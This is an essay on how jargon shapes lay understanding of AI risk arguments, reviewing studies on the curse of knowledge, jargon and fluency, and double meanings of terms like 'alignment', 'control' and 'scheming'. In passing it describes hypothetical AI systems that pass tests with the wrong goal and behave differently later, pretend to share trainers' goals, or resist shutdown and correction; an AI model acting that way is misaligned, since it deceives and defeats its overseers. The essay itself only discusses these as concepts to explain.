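The experiments show that ordinary people know what a law sounds like and can imitate it. It is harder to establish whether they do this to give the text authority, and a blog post on contract drafting, *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, rejects that explanation. Imitation alone could explain much of the style of AI risk prose. People writing their first LessWrong post have usually read many others and know that they contain thought experiments, numerical probabilities and phrases like "conditional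 on".

### Guessing what other people know

Even writers who want to be clear can misjudge their readers, because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the curse of knowledge in 1989.

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, had people tap out well-known songs with their fingers while listeners tried to name them. According to the blog post *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune Most Likely Not* (2019), the tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads while the listeners heard only tapping.

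Tapping conveys a song very poorly, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to writing. The tappers also weren't experts, and the listeners presumably knew most of the songs already. An outsider reading about corrigibility is worse off in that respect, because the concept is unfamiliar.

Pamela Hinds studied the effect of expertise more directly in 1999. According to the training company OpenSesame, her experiment asked people to predict how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. The result is a reason to doubt that the people who know a subject best are the best judges of how much explanation it needs, although learning to use voicemail isn't much like following an argument.

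The bias also seems hard to correct. In the four experiments in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. People's own knowledge consistently distorts such estimates. Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that an explicit warning about the bias did not reduce it.

Learning how others actually performed does seem to help. Loewenstein, Weber and Moore found that the bias shrank when people had experience of the task and saw the real performance they had been trying to predict. *Lifting the curse of knowing* reports that feedback also helped people who had private information about whether a remark was sarcastic and had to guess how the listener would take it.

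Conversation can supply this kind of feedback. In *What's in a Name?*, two "experts" played a communication game with partners who knew only some of the same names for things. The experts became better at judging which names a partner knew after seeing how the partner described things. Partners sometimes knew a name and didn't use it, so the clues were imperfect, but a writer doesn't get even these while writing. Two experts are too few to generalise from.

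Forum writers get plenty of comments and votes after they post, but mostly from readers who understood enough of the post to finish it. Somebody who gave up at "orthogonality" is unlikely to leave a comment saying so. The reader who asked what "foom" meant gave the writers useful feedback that they rarely get.

### Inferential distance

The community has had its own account of this problem since October 2007, when Yudkowsky published *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He argues that people systematically underestimate inferential distance, the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim being made.

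Yudkowsky's post gives an evolutionary explanation. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and members shared most of their background knowledge. Somebody who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Anyone who made a claim without obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks people still judge claims this way, although a scientific conclusion can now be a hundred steps from common knowledge. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and their listeners decide that they are crazy.

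Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned how well simple theories have done in the history of science. Other people may find the point interesting but hardly decisive.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a reader believes that a computer only does what its programmers wrote. Before the sentence "inner alignment is unsolved" can worry this reader, somebody has to explain that:

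1. developers train modern AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line;
2. training rewards what a system does, whatever its reason for doing it;
3. several different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training;
4. a system with the wrong goal could therefore pass its tests and behave differently later.

Replacing "inner alignment" with "giving the machine the right goal" would remove the jargon but leave all four steps unexplained. The idea of inferential distance is most useful here because it distinguishes unfamiliar words from missing explanations.

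The laboratory research supports Yudkowsky's main claim, that explainers overestimate their listeners, but gives less support to his evolutionary explanation. Most of the experiments involve a single item, such as a song or the answer to a trivia question, and people misjudge these too. If the error came from a hunter-gatherer past in which nobody had to explain more than one new thing at a time, people should be fairly good at judging one new thing. Yudkowsky also mentions "self-anchoring", the habit of modelling other minds on one's own, which may be a sufficient explanation by itself.

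Yudkowsky advises writers to build their argument from what the audience already knows or accepts. This is sensible, but writers first have to find out what that is, and the experiments suggest that guessing is unreliable. Pohl and Hell's result also implies that reading about inferential distance won't do much to correct a writer's guesses. People in the field still use Yudkowsky's post. A 2025 account of briefing more than 70 lawmakers about AI links to it.

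Writers can also blame inferential distance when readers are unconvinced, and never consider that a step in their argument might be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, the biologist is right about evolution, so the only question is why the listener doesn't see it. AI risk arguments are much less settled than evolution, and critics such as Hanson disagree with them despite knowing the steps well.

### The field's advice to itself

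Some people in the field now recommend dropping the jargon in public. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a short guide from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has a section headed "Skip the jargon". The guide reduces the argument to two points: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control them. It suggests saying "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". It adds, "We're trying to communicate an important problem, not show off," which is close to Brown, Anicich and Galinsky's theory of why people use jargon.

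The replacements are easier to understand, but they don't mean quite the same thing. Existential risk covers more than extinction, and an AI with the right goals might be safe even if nobody could control it. The two-point version leaves out why control might fail, which is the part that takes a lot of background to follow. The guide also advises listening first to learn what the other person thinks, which fits the research on feedback better than its list of substitute words does. The Center for AI Safety cites no tests of the advice or the list.

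*KISS AI Safety* supports its four-sentence pitch with "I have tried it and it works", but doesn't mention how many people heard the pitch or whether "works" means that they understood it, believed it or acted on it. The post also claims that climate change is harder to pitch, and challenges readers to explain the greenhouse effect in four sentences. A commenter responded with an explanation that is about as short as the AI pitch and includes the mechanism. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but blocks much of the heat on its way out, so the planet warms until it loses as much energy as it receives, like water rising in a sink with a partly blocked drain.

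*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, has more research behind it, but it cites no particular study for most of its tips, on the grounds that virtually all of the literature agrees on them. That agreement is some evidence for the tips, but much of the literature deals with regulators and doctors, who usually have an official role and records of past cases. People who warn about an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophe to point to.

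The Center for AI Safety's guide recommends testing messages on the target audience and revising them in response. Neither the guide nor *KISS AI Safety* reports a test that compares its plain wording with the jargon it replaces. A small test would only require giving each version to a few dozen outsiders and asking them to explain the argument back.

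## What does jargon do to a lay reader?

In studies on subjects such as surgical robots, floods and bladder cancer, psychologists and communication researchers have found that jargon usually makes a text feel harder to read, but that its effect on belief is much less consistent. It can turn lay readers against a sound text, as advice to drop jargon assumes, but it can also make a bad explanation seem better than it is.

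### Hard words and resistant readers

People treat processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy or hard to read, as evidence about its content. Familiar things are usually easy to take in, so readers who find a text easy tend to infer that its content is familiar, and then that it is safe or true. Readers who struggle may hold the difficulty against the subject, even if only the wording was hard.

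*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill et al., 2019) tested the effect of jargon on 650 American adults from an online panel. Participants read three short paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph put the technology in context, explained how it worked and described possible risks. Half the participants read versions with ten jargon terms per paragraph, and the other half read versions with simpler words instead. The researchers also varied whether participants could hover over a term to see its definition.

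Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) quotes an example of jargon from a paragraph on surgical robots: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." In the plain version, the explanation was that programming makes the robot move more steadily and exactly.

People who read the paragraphs with jargon rated them 4.57 out of 7 for ease on average, compared with 5.27 for the plain versions. Adding definitions made no difference to these ratings, although the definitions used the same words as the plain text. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon makes reading feel harder whether or not people can find out what it means.

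This conclusion may underrate definitions. Readers had to look up each one separately, so seeing them all meant stopping thirty times in nine sentences. Explaining a term inside the sentence, as the breath-test summary did with "a very serious lung disease", might work better. The scale may also exaggerate the gap, because one of its items was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and people who have just read ten unfamiliar terms are almost bound to disagree with that.

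The effects on belief were small. Bullock and colleagues estimated them as a chain, in which jargon makes reading harder, harder reading makes people resist the message, and resistance makes the technology seem riskier. Resistance here means arguing back in one's head or feeling that the text is pushy. In their model, removing the jargon raised ease by 0.73 points, each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk:

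0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11

By this route, plain wording lowered perceived risk by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale and, by a similar calculation, raised support for the technologies by 0.08 points. Bullock and colleagues describe these effects as large because the models explain about 20% of the variation in people's answers. But that figure covers everything in the model, and much of it comes from differences in people's resistance, whatever caused them.

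Only the first link in the chain is experimental, because the researchers randomly assigned who read jargon but not who found the text hard or who resisted it. Somebody who already disliked self-driving cars might have found the paragraph annoying, called it hard to read and rated the cars as dangerous, regardless of the jargon. Participants also rated the risk of each technology straight after reading its paragraph and answered the questions about resistance only at the end, although in the model resistance causes the risk ratings. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure of the causal order.

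The study also didn't test comprehension, so we don't know whether people who found the text hard understood it less. The definitions may still have helped. People who could see them supported the technologies by 0.22 points more, nearly three times the effect that came through ease of reading.

### Feeling like an outsider

The same 650 people also answered questions about themselves. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports that jargon made them identify less with the science community. People who identified less with it also tended to be less interested in science and less confident that they understood it.

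Participants who had read jargon were more likely to report that they weren't good at science or weren't qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led the study, told Ohio State News that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong". Reagans and colleagues noted that jargon can lead a group to see people as outsiders, but in Shulman's study the readers saw themselves that way.

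This isn't independent support for the findings on risk and resistance, because the participants and the texts were the same. It also comes from one survey that took about twenty minutes, so the feeling might have worn off within hours. If it does last, it could matter a good deal for AI risk, where writers often want members of the public to form a view and press politicians about it. People who decide that the subject isn't for them are unlikely to do either, even if they don't disagree with the argument.

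### Whether urgency removes the effect

In February 2020, Ohio State News reported that Shulman and colleagues had studied about twenty political and scientific topics, "all with the same results". Within weeks, the researchers ran an experiment that gave a different result for one topic.

*Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) surveyed 393 Americans between 24 March and 4 April, when most states were in the early stages of lockdown. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or the government's policy for national emergencies, either in plain words or with twenty jargon terms in the main passage. Jargon lowered ratings of how easy readers found the text by 0.74 points for the policy text and 0.47 points for the flood text, but had no detectable effect for the COVID-19 text.

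Shulman and Bullock attribute this to motivation. People who badly want to know something concentrate on the content and put up with the wording, while people who don't much care judge a text by how it feels to read. If so, AI risk writers could use jargon safely with readers who already think of AI as an emergency, but those readers least need persuading.

The evidence that urgency reduces the negative effects of jargon is weaker than it looks. The effect of jargon differed significantly between the COVID-19 text and the policy text, but not between the COVID-19 text and the flood text, which is the closer comparison because both describe a physical danger. The study also used only one set of messages per topic. Shulman and Bullock point out that the COVID-19 jargon may have become familiar because the news had been full of the topic for weeks. In that case, urgency would help only indirectly,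 by leading journalists to repeat the words until readers knew them.

Recruitment was slow, so Shulman and Bullock raised the payment from $0.80 to $2.00. The better-paid participants, who took part up to a week later, found the texts 0.67 points harder than the earlier participants did. That difference is about as large as the biggest effect of jargon, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

### When jargon makes an explanation look better

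Separate research in cognitive psychology has found that people often prefer explanations that contain jargon. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tried to reconcile this with the evidence that jargon puts people off, using nine experiments with a total of 6,698 participants.

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed three differences between the studies that found benefits from jargon and those that found harm. The studies that found benefits had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. Those that found harm had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible the result was. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore varied all three factors.

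One of their questions was why some candy gives off sparks when people crush it. A circular explanation repeats the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." The version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. This sounds like physics, but it still doesn't explain why crushing candy produces light. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy can absorb and give off again as visible light. Minimal explanations gave part of this mechanism.

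The table shows how jargon changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Explanation | How the jargon got in | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10* |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Added | −0.02* | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
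| Complete | Added | −0.08* | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. It usually made explanations harder to understand, whatever their quality. Bullock and colleagues' results fit this pattern because the researchers replaced plain words with jargon in texts that already explained how the technology worked, then asked readers how easy the texts were to read.

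A writer who wants to satisfy readers would do better to explain the mechanism than to add jargon. The plain circular versions scored about 2.8 for satisfaction, and adding jargon raised that to about 3.5. The plain complete versions scored about 4.4. The comparison between circular and complete versions is rough because different people rated them.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume the jargon fills the gaps in an explanation. Even people who know nothing about candy can tell that "because candy is crushed" leaves something out. When they see "charged leptons", they suppose this is the missing part and that someone who knew physics would see how it fits.

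To test this, the researchers asked more than 1,000 people how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer sound more expert, but that alone does not seem to explain the rise, because it did the same for writers of complete explanations without making those explanations more satisfying.

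Readers found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon in them, even when the jargon was invented and so could teach them nothing. In one experiment, a circular explanation of how food waste produces greenhouse gases referred to "dryholysis and egenacidosis", which rearrange the letters of "hydrolysis" and "acidogenesis". The effect also appeared in a later experiment with 1,012 people, in which the explanations looked like social media posts.

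Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but less so after people tried to explain the subject themselves. After 512 people had rated some circular explanations, they wrote their own explanations and then rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points and satisfaction with the plain versions rose slightly, which cut the advantage of jargon roughly in half. Asking people a follow-up question they couldn't answer from the circular explanation also reduced this advantage.

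Participants in this experiment also wrote their own explanations of the subject. People who had read jargon expected to explain it better than people who had read plain text. But among the 374 participants who made a proper attempt, nearly 78% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained none. Another group rated the explanations that kept the jargon almost a point higher than those written after plain text, while those that dropped it were not reliably better. The people who kept the jargon may have been better explainers anyway. Still, a term could plausibly spread from person to person because it sounds informed.

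This could easily happen with AI risk arguments. The sentence "AI systems will resist shutdown because they tend to keep themselves running" is circular, and an attentive reader would probably notice. "AI systems tend to keep themselves running because of instrumental convergence" sounds much more like an explanation. Unlike "dryholysis", instrumental convergence is a real thesis with an argument behind it, but a newcomer who doesn't know the argument learns no more from the term than from an invented word. If Cruz and Lombrozo are right, some newcomers will feel they have heard an explanation and won't ask for the missing steps.

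Cruz and Lombrozo think their results depend on readers accepting the jargon as legitimate, and that a more sceptical audience might react differently. Readers may accept "base excision repair" because it sounds like biology. "Foom" doesn't sound like a term from any academic field, and a reader who thinks AI risk is science fiction has little reason to assume that serious work lies behind "treacherous turn".

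Trusting jargon can be reasonable. In Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), Tania Lombrozo says jargon can often be "a good cue to expertise". Readers can't check every claim themselves, and a technical term is at least a sign that specialists may be able to. In several of the experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true.

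### Easy texts and overconfident readers

Plain language may have the opposite drawback. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. People who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and had less desire to consult an expert. This reported tendency among readers of simplified science is called the easiness effect.

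Scharrer's group attributes this to readers mistaking clear writing for a simple subject. A well-written account of a drug's effect on the heart is easy to follow, but cardiology is still complicated. Readers who understand the account can't tell from it whether the evidence is good or what the writer left out.

The group has also found the effect with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a study in which 73 Germans helped an imaginary friend with health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read articles from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*, and articles for medical experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and felt less need to ask an expert. A tabloid and a medical news service probably differ in more than their jargon, so this study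 is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than the 2012 experiment.

AI risk writers often address people who already have an opinion about AI. Scharrer and colleagues tested the effect of prior beliefs with 43 German students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read two texts attributing climate change to human activities and two attributing it to natural causes. One text in each pair was full of technical terms.

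When a text agreed with the students' beliefs, they rated its author as more credible if the wording was easy (5.40 out of 7) than if it was difficult (3.95). They were also less keen to consult an expert after reading the easy version (3.88 compared with 4.86). When a text contradicted their beliefs, the wording made no significant difference to either rating. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording influences people only when they already agree with the claim.

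This conclusion is less certain for agreement itself. The students had also rated the claims before reading, so the change in their agreement can be measured. Among claims they believed, the easy texts left agreement almost unchanged (from 5.58 to 5.63), while the difficult texts lowered it (from 5.30 to 4.79). Among claims they rejected, the easy texts raised agreement from 2.63 to 3.16, while the difficult texts barely changed it (from 2.88 to 2.95). The advantage of easy wording was about half a point in both cases. With only 43 students, these estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that plain wording has no effect on sceptics.

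It also suggests that the name "easiness effect" can be misleading. When students already believed a claim, the difficult text made them less sure of it, while the easy text had no notable effect. After reading a difficult text, more than a third of students explicitly said that it being hard to understand was a reason for their judgement.

Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying levels of jargon. Unlike earlier studies, they did not find that plain wording made people overestimate their ability to judge the text or think the author less expert. It did make the author seem more honest and better intentioned. The study was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with new materials, so it doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong.

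In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies. Those who watched plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Some participants first watched a video meant to counteract this effect, but it made no difference.

The studies may disagree partly because a plain-language summary changes much more than the jargon, since it also leaves out technical detail and explains why the study matters. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 2012 and 2021 experiments changed only technical terms and abbreviations. Milder changes in wording may produce less overconfidence, and Fick and colleagues were looking for a middle ground between obscure and oversimplified text. For now, the largest of these studies is a good reason not to assume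 that all plain text makes readers overconfident.

A text can also gain readers' trust by looking scientific. Salzmann and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people found texts more credible if they had scientific features such as references and details of method. A writer can keep these features and still replace the jargon.

If the easiness effect applies to AI risk, plain writing would persuade more people but leave some of them too sure of their own judgement. It would do the same for a bad argument, including one that AI is perfectly safe. Earlier experiments by Scharrer's group found the effect even when the source was obviously not credible.

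### What this predicts for a warning

Hard wording could strengthen or weaken a warning. It might make the thing described seem unfamiliar and therefore dangerous, which is what the writer wants, but it might also make readers doubt the text, which would give them less reason to worry.

The best-known evidence that hard-to-pronounce words sound dangerous comes from *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009). Twenty students imagined reading food labels and rated the additives from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). The additives' names were all invented and twelve letters long. Some were fairly easy to say, such as "Magnalroxate", and others were difficult, such as "Hnegripitrom". Additives with difficult names got an average harm rating of 4.12, compared with 3.70 for those with easy names. In a second study, with 15 students, the gap was bigger. The difficult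 names also seemed newer, which partly explained why they seemed more harmful.

In a third study, 35 students rated amusement-park rides by name. Students who wanted to avoid feeling sick thought the rides with difficult names were riskier, and students who wanted excitement thought they were more adventurous. Difficult names therefore made the rides seem more intense, whether or not the students wanted intensity. Song and Schwarz suggested that hard-to-pronounce product names might alert consumers to real hazards.

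The finding has not held up well. Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, repeated the test with new names and could not reproduce the effect, except when the difficult names were also longer. They conclude that it depended heavily on the particular names. The original additive studies used only five easy names and five difficult ones, so a few sinister-sounding words could have produced the result. In the ride study, the difficult names were also longer, averaging about eleven letters (such as "Vaiveahtoishi"), while the easy ones averaged about seven (such as "Chunta").

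It would therefore be rash to expect "mesa-optimizer" to frighten people just because it is awkward to say. Even if names on their own had a reliable effect, it might not carry over to a whole argument, because a reader can also judge the reasoning and the writer, whereas somebody looking at an unknown additive on a label has only the name to judge.

Bullock and colleagues' experiment can't show which of the two predictions is right. Readers given jargon perceived more risk, but the texts introduced technologies that people might want to adopt, such as a surgical robot. A reader who distrusted the text could easily end up distrusting the technology too. Distrusting a warning about AI would instead incline a reader to think that AI is safer than the writer claims.

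The 2020 study of COVID-19, flooding and emergency policy is more useful here, because all of its texts aimed to make people aware of a future risk. The table shows the results for the policy text, where jargon reduced ease of reading the most. The second column shows the effect jargon had by making the text harder to read. The third shows any other effect it had, which Shulman and Bullock estimated for all three topics together. The last column adds the two.

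| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Through harder reading | Apart from that | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the message | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.12 |
| Credibility of the message | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Risk to society | −0.14 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| Danger to oneself | +0.29 | +0.01 | +0.30 |

The second column gives some support to both predictions. People who found the text harder to read tended to find the message less credible and see a smaller risk to society, as one would expect if they doubted the text. But they also tended to feel in more personal danger. Again, the researchers didn't control who found the text hard, and anxious people may have had more trouble concentrating in the last week of March 2020.

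Shulman and Bullock concentrate on that column and conclude that writers should avoid jargon outside a crisis. But the third column shows that, among people who found the text equally easy, those who had read jargon thought it more credible and the risk to society greater. The sums are small and untested for significance, and they are valid only if the third column is the same for every topic. They still give little reason to think that jargon made this warning less convincing overall. Perhaps jargon made the writer sound like an expert, as it did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, and this made up for the extra effort of reading it.

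The effect of jargon in an AI warning could therefore depend on whether the reader is judging the danger or the writer. A reader who already trusts the writer might take "mesa-optimizer" as a sign that the danger is strange and that specialists are working on it, while one who is still deciding might take it as a reason to stop reading. Jargon could even leave the same person more worried but less willing to get involved, if it makes AI seem alien and the reader feel unqualified to discuss it.

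Borrowed words such as "alignment" and "control" are easy to read, so lay readers shouldn't resist them as they do difficult words, and probably won't look for an explanation either.

None of these experiments used a text about catastrophic risk from AI. The closest were the paragraphs on self-driving cars and surgical robots, whose dangers readers can picture without a long argument. The results are a reasonable guide to how unfamiliar words feel to readers, but a much weaker guide to whether people will believe that a machine might one day resist correction.

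Researchers who test this on AI warnings will need to ask people separately how dangerous AI seems and how much they believe the text. A single question about concern would mix the two. If jargon made AI seem more frightening but the text less believable, the effects could cancel out, and it would look as if wording didn't matter.

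## What do outsiders take the terms to mean?

Ordinary words used in a technical sense could mislead outsiders more than unfamiliar terms, because readers who misunderstand them have no reason to check. Somebody who doesn't know the word "corrigibility" can look it up, but somebody who reads that a company has "aligned" its chatbot will probably assume the ordinary meaning and read on.

### Familiar words in climate reports

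Climate scientists have studied this problem more directly than AI researchers have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses many terms that also have everyday meanings. In 2021, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about eight of them. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of the interviewees connected "sustainable development" with technological improvements, 40% thought an "unprecedented transition" was an unplanned or unpredictable one, and 35% confused "mitigation" with mediation or negotiation. These figures are rough, since 35% is only seven people. Even people who seemed to understand a term often connected it to a subject other than climate change.

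Bruine de Bruin's group recommended clearer wording, which Reinsberg and colleagues tested on 285 people, mostly university students. Half read the IPCC's sentences and half reworded ones. "Carbon dioxide removal", for example, became "removing carbon dioxide from the air". Everyone then defined the terms, and two coders gave each definition 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly correct or 1 for correct. The average score was 0.54 with the IPCC's wording and 0.66 with the new wording.

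Some of the new sentences contained part of the answer, so people could score points by repeating them. The biggest improvement was for carbon dioxide removal, where the rewording stated what the carbon dioxide was removed from. Plain wording can also introduce errors. Another rewording described tipping points as the stage "where it is too late to stop climate change", but strictly, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts to a new state.

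People were poor judges of whether they understood a term. They found the reworded sentence about "adaptation" easier but defined the word no better, and they were confident about "mitigation" even though many of their definitions were poor. The clearer wording also didn't significantly change how strongly people intended to live more sustainably (5.33 out of 7, compared with 5.18).

Neither study included coined terms, so they can't show that borrowed words are worse than coined ones. They do show why surveys of familiarity with AI vocabulary need careful interpretation. Almost everybody has heard the word "alignment", but some may know it only from car maintenance. Asking people to define it, as Reinsberg and colleagues did with the climate terms, would reveal much more than asking whether they recognise it.

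### Six words with two meanings

The table compares the specialist senses of six terms with plausible everyday readings. The everyday readings are not survey results.

| Term | Specialist sense | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Often, preventing an AI catastrophe in particular | Not being hurt, cheated or spied on |
| Alignment | Making a system pursue what its designers or users intend | Agreement or moral harmony |
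| Control | Being able to stop or correct a system | Being in charge of it |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks | A machine with a human-like mind |
| Scheming | Pretending to share the trainers' goal in order to pursue another one later | Plotting, usually out of malice |
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential | A threat to something's survival, such as a company's |

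The best-documented confusion is about "safety". In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao discusses "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known 2016 paper by researchers who have worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Hao says the public expects a safe system to respect their privacy and not make damaging judgements about them, but that the paper explicitly excludes such problems. When companies announce they are investing in safety, people may assume the companies are addressing these problems.

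Hao takes the paper's "safety" to mean preventing AI from becoming "rogue and misaligned". Marketplace's introduction describes the researchers' concern more broadly, as systems that behave in unintended ways, which could include a robot dropping a plate. Governments have used the word even more broadly. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele point out in *The terminology of AI regulation* that President Biden's 2023 executive order used "AI safety" for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to nuclear threats.

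Coleman and colleagues explain "alignment" as designing AI systems to encode human values. This is a common definition, but the term can also mean making a system do what its designers or users intend. An AI that carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned in the second sense, though few people would say it encoded human values. Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. If somebody loses a job because of a biased program, calling the program misaligned makes the harm sound like a matter of technical adjustment.

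People also confuse "control" with "alignment". When Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotype of an alignment researcher, they treat the "control problem" as the difficulty of specifying complex human objectives in code, which is closer to alignment. The Center for AI Safety does the reverse in its guide, where it suggests replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". The two are different because a developer might be able to shut down a system even if its goals were wrong. Outsiders often use "control" in a third sense, to ask which companies or governments are in charge of AI, but changing the owner would not help if nobody could stop the system.

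AGI has a similar problem. Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, describes it as the point at which AI matches or surpasses humans on a variety of tasks, and complains that companies have made it a business milestone although it is unclear how anyone would know they had reached it. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, a critique of misleading AI vocabulary, uses a much more demanding definition that includes consciousness, intentions "and maybe even emotions", and gives examples such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

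A reader with Rehak's definition in mind could dismiss warnings about AGI because machines don't have feelings, even though the core AI risk argument only requires a very capable machine that pursues a goal. Rehak also reassures readers that a neural network would never get bored and refuse to cooperate, and that an AI system can't decide to change its programmed objectives. But the risk argument is mainly about a system that keeps its objective and resists people who try to change it.

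LaCroix and colleagues, who criticise double meanings in AI vocabulary, provide the clearest mismatch for "scheming". They translate the word as "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives". This leaves out the pretence that makes scheming worrying, so it would also cover a chatbot that follows instructions to sell shoes.

People tend to use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, as Bristow and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety's guide do. This leaves out a future in which people survive under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which many specialists would count as an existential catastrophe.

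These examples all come from journalists, academics and advocates, not from tests of ordinary readers. People who write about AI professionally presumably know the vocabulary better than most, so the public may well be more confused.

### Who gains from two meanings

LaCroix and colleagues think the use of "alignment" is one case of a wider practice in which a speaker benefits from a word's everyday meaning but falls back on its technical one if challenged. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", and argue that it persists because the everyday meaning attracts attention and money.

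Critics of humanlike terms for AI have one of their best examples in "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that popularised the technique, is less cautious in its title than in its text, which leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'". In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 and then seeing whether anybody could be convinced that the program understood something.

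The examples show that many AI terms have two meanings, but LaCroix and colleagues don't measure how often the public is misled or how much anyone gains from it. They argue that glosslighting contributes to both hype and panic, and that both serve the accumulation of capital. It is easier to see how "alignment" could help to sell a chatbot than how "scheming" could. The theory is also hard to test, because if reassuring and frightening words both count as hype, almost any striking term would fit it.

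They also provide a list of literal descriptions for researchers to use with journalists, policymakers and the public. Some of them are:

| Term | Suggested description |
|---|---|
| Attention | Weighted similarity operations |
| Friendliness | Alignment constraints or guardrails |
| Hallucination | Output divergence from training distribution |
| Superintelligence | Speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory |

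Few newspaper readers would find "weighted similarity operations" helpful. The description of "friendliness" uses the word "alignment", which is also on the list of terms to avoid. The description of "hallucination" seems to contradict the rest of the paper, where LaCroix and colleagues explain that when a model invents a citation, it is producing a sequence that is statistically likely given its training data.

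The description of "superintelligence" isn't neutral. A definition should let people tell whether something is a superintelligence, but "speculative" and "non-existent" are judgments about whether any exist or ever will. The description also refers to a "scaling trajectory", although the term means a kind of system, which developers might build in some other way. "An AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field" is plainer, and people can accept it whether they expect such a system next year or never.

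LaCroix and colleagues present the list as an aid, not a set of rules, and accept that specialists may need shorthand. Many of the descriptions make a system sound less like a person, but replacing "superintelligence" with their description would prejudge part of the argument about AI risk.

### Mental words for machines

Words that describe minds, such as "scheming" and "deception", are the hardest to replace. Critics object that these words imply machines have abilities they lack. Rehak distinguishes observable behaviour from action, which also involves things like intention and meaning. He would not call the movement of a factory robot's arm an action. Inie et al. (2024) discuss the argument that personified language makes AI systems seem more powerful than they are and obscures their possible harms.

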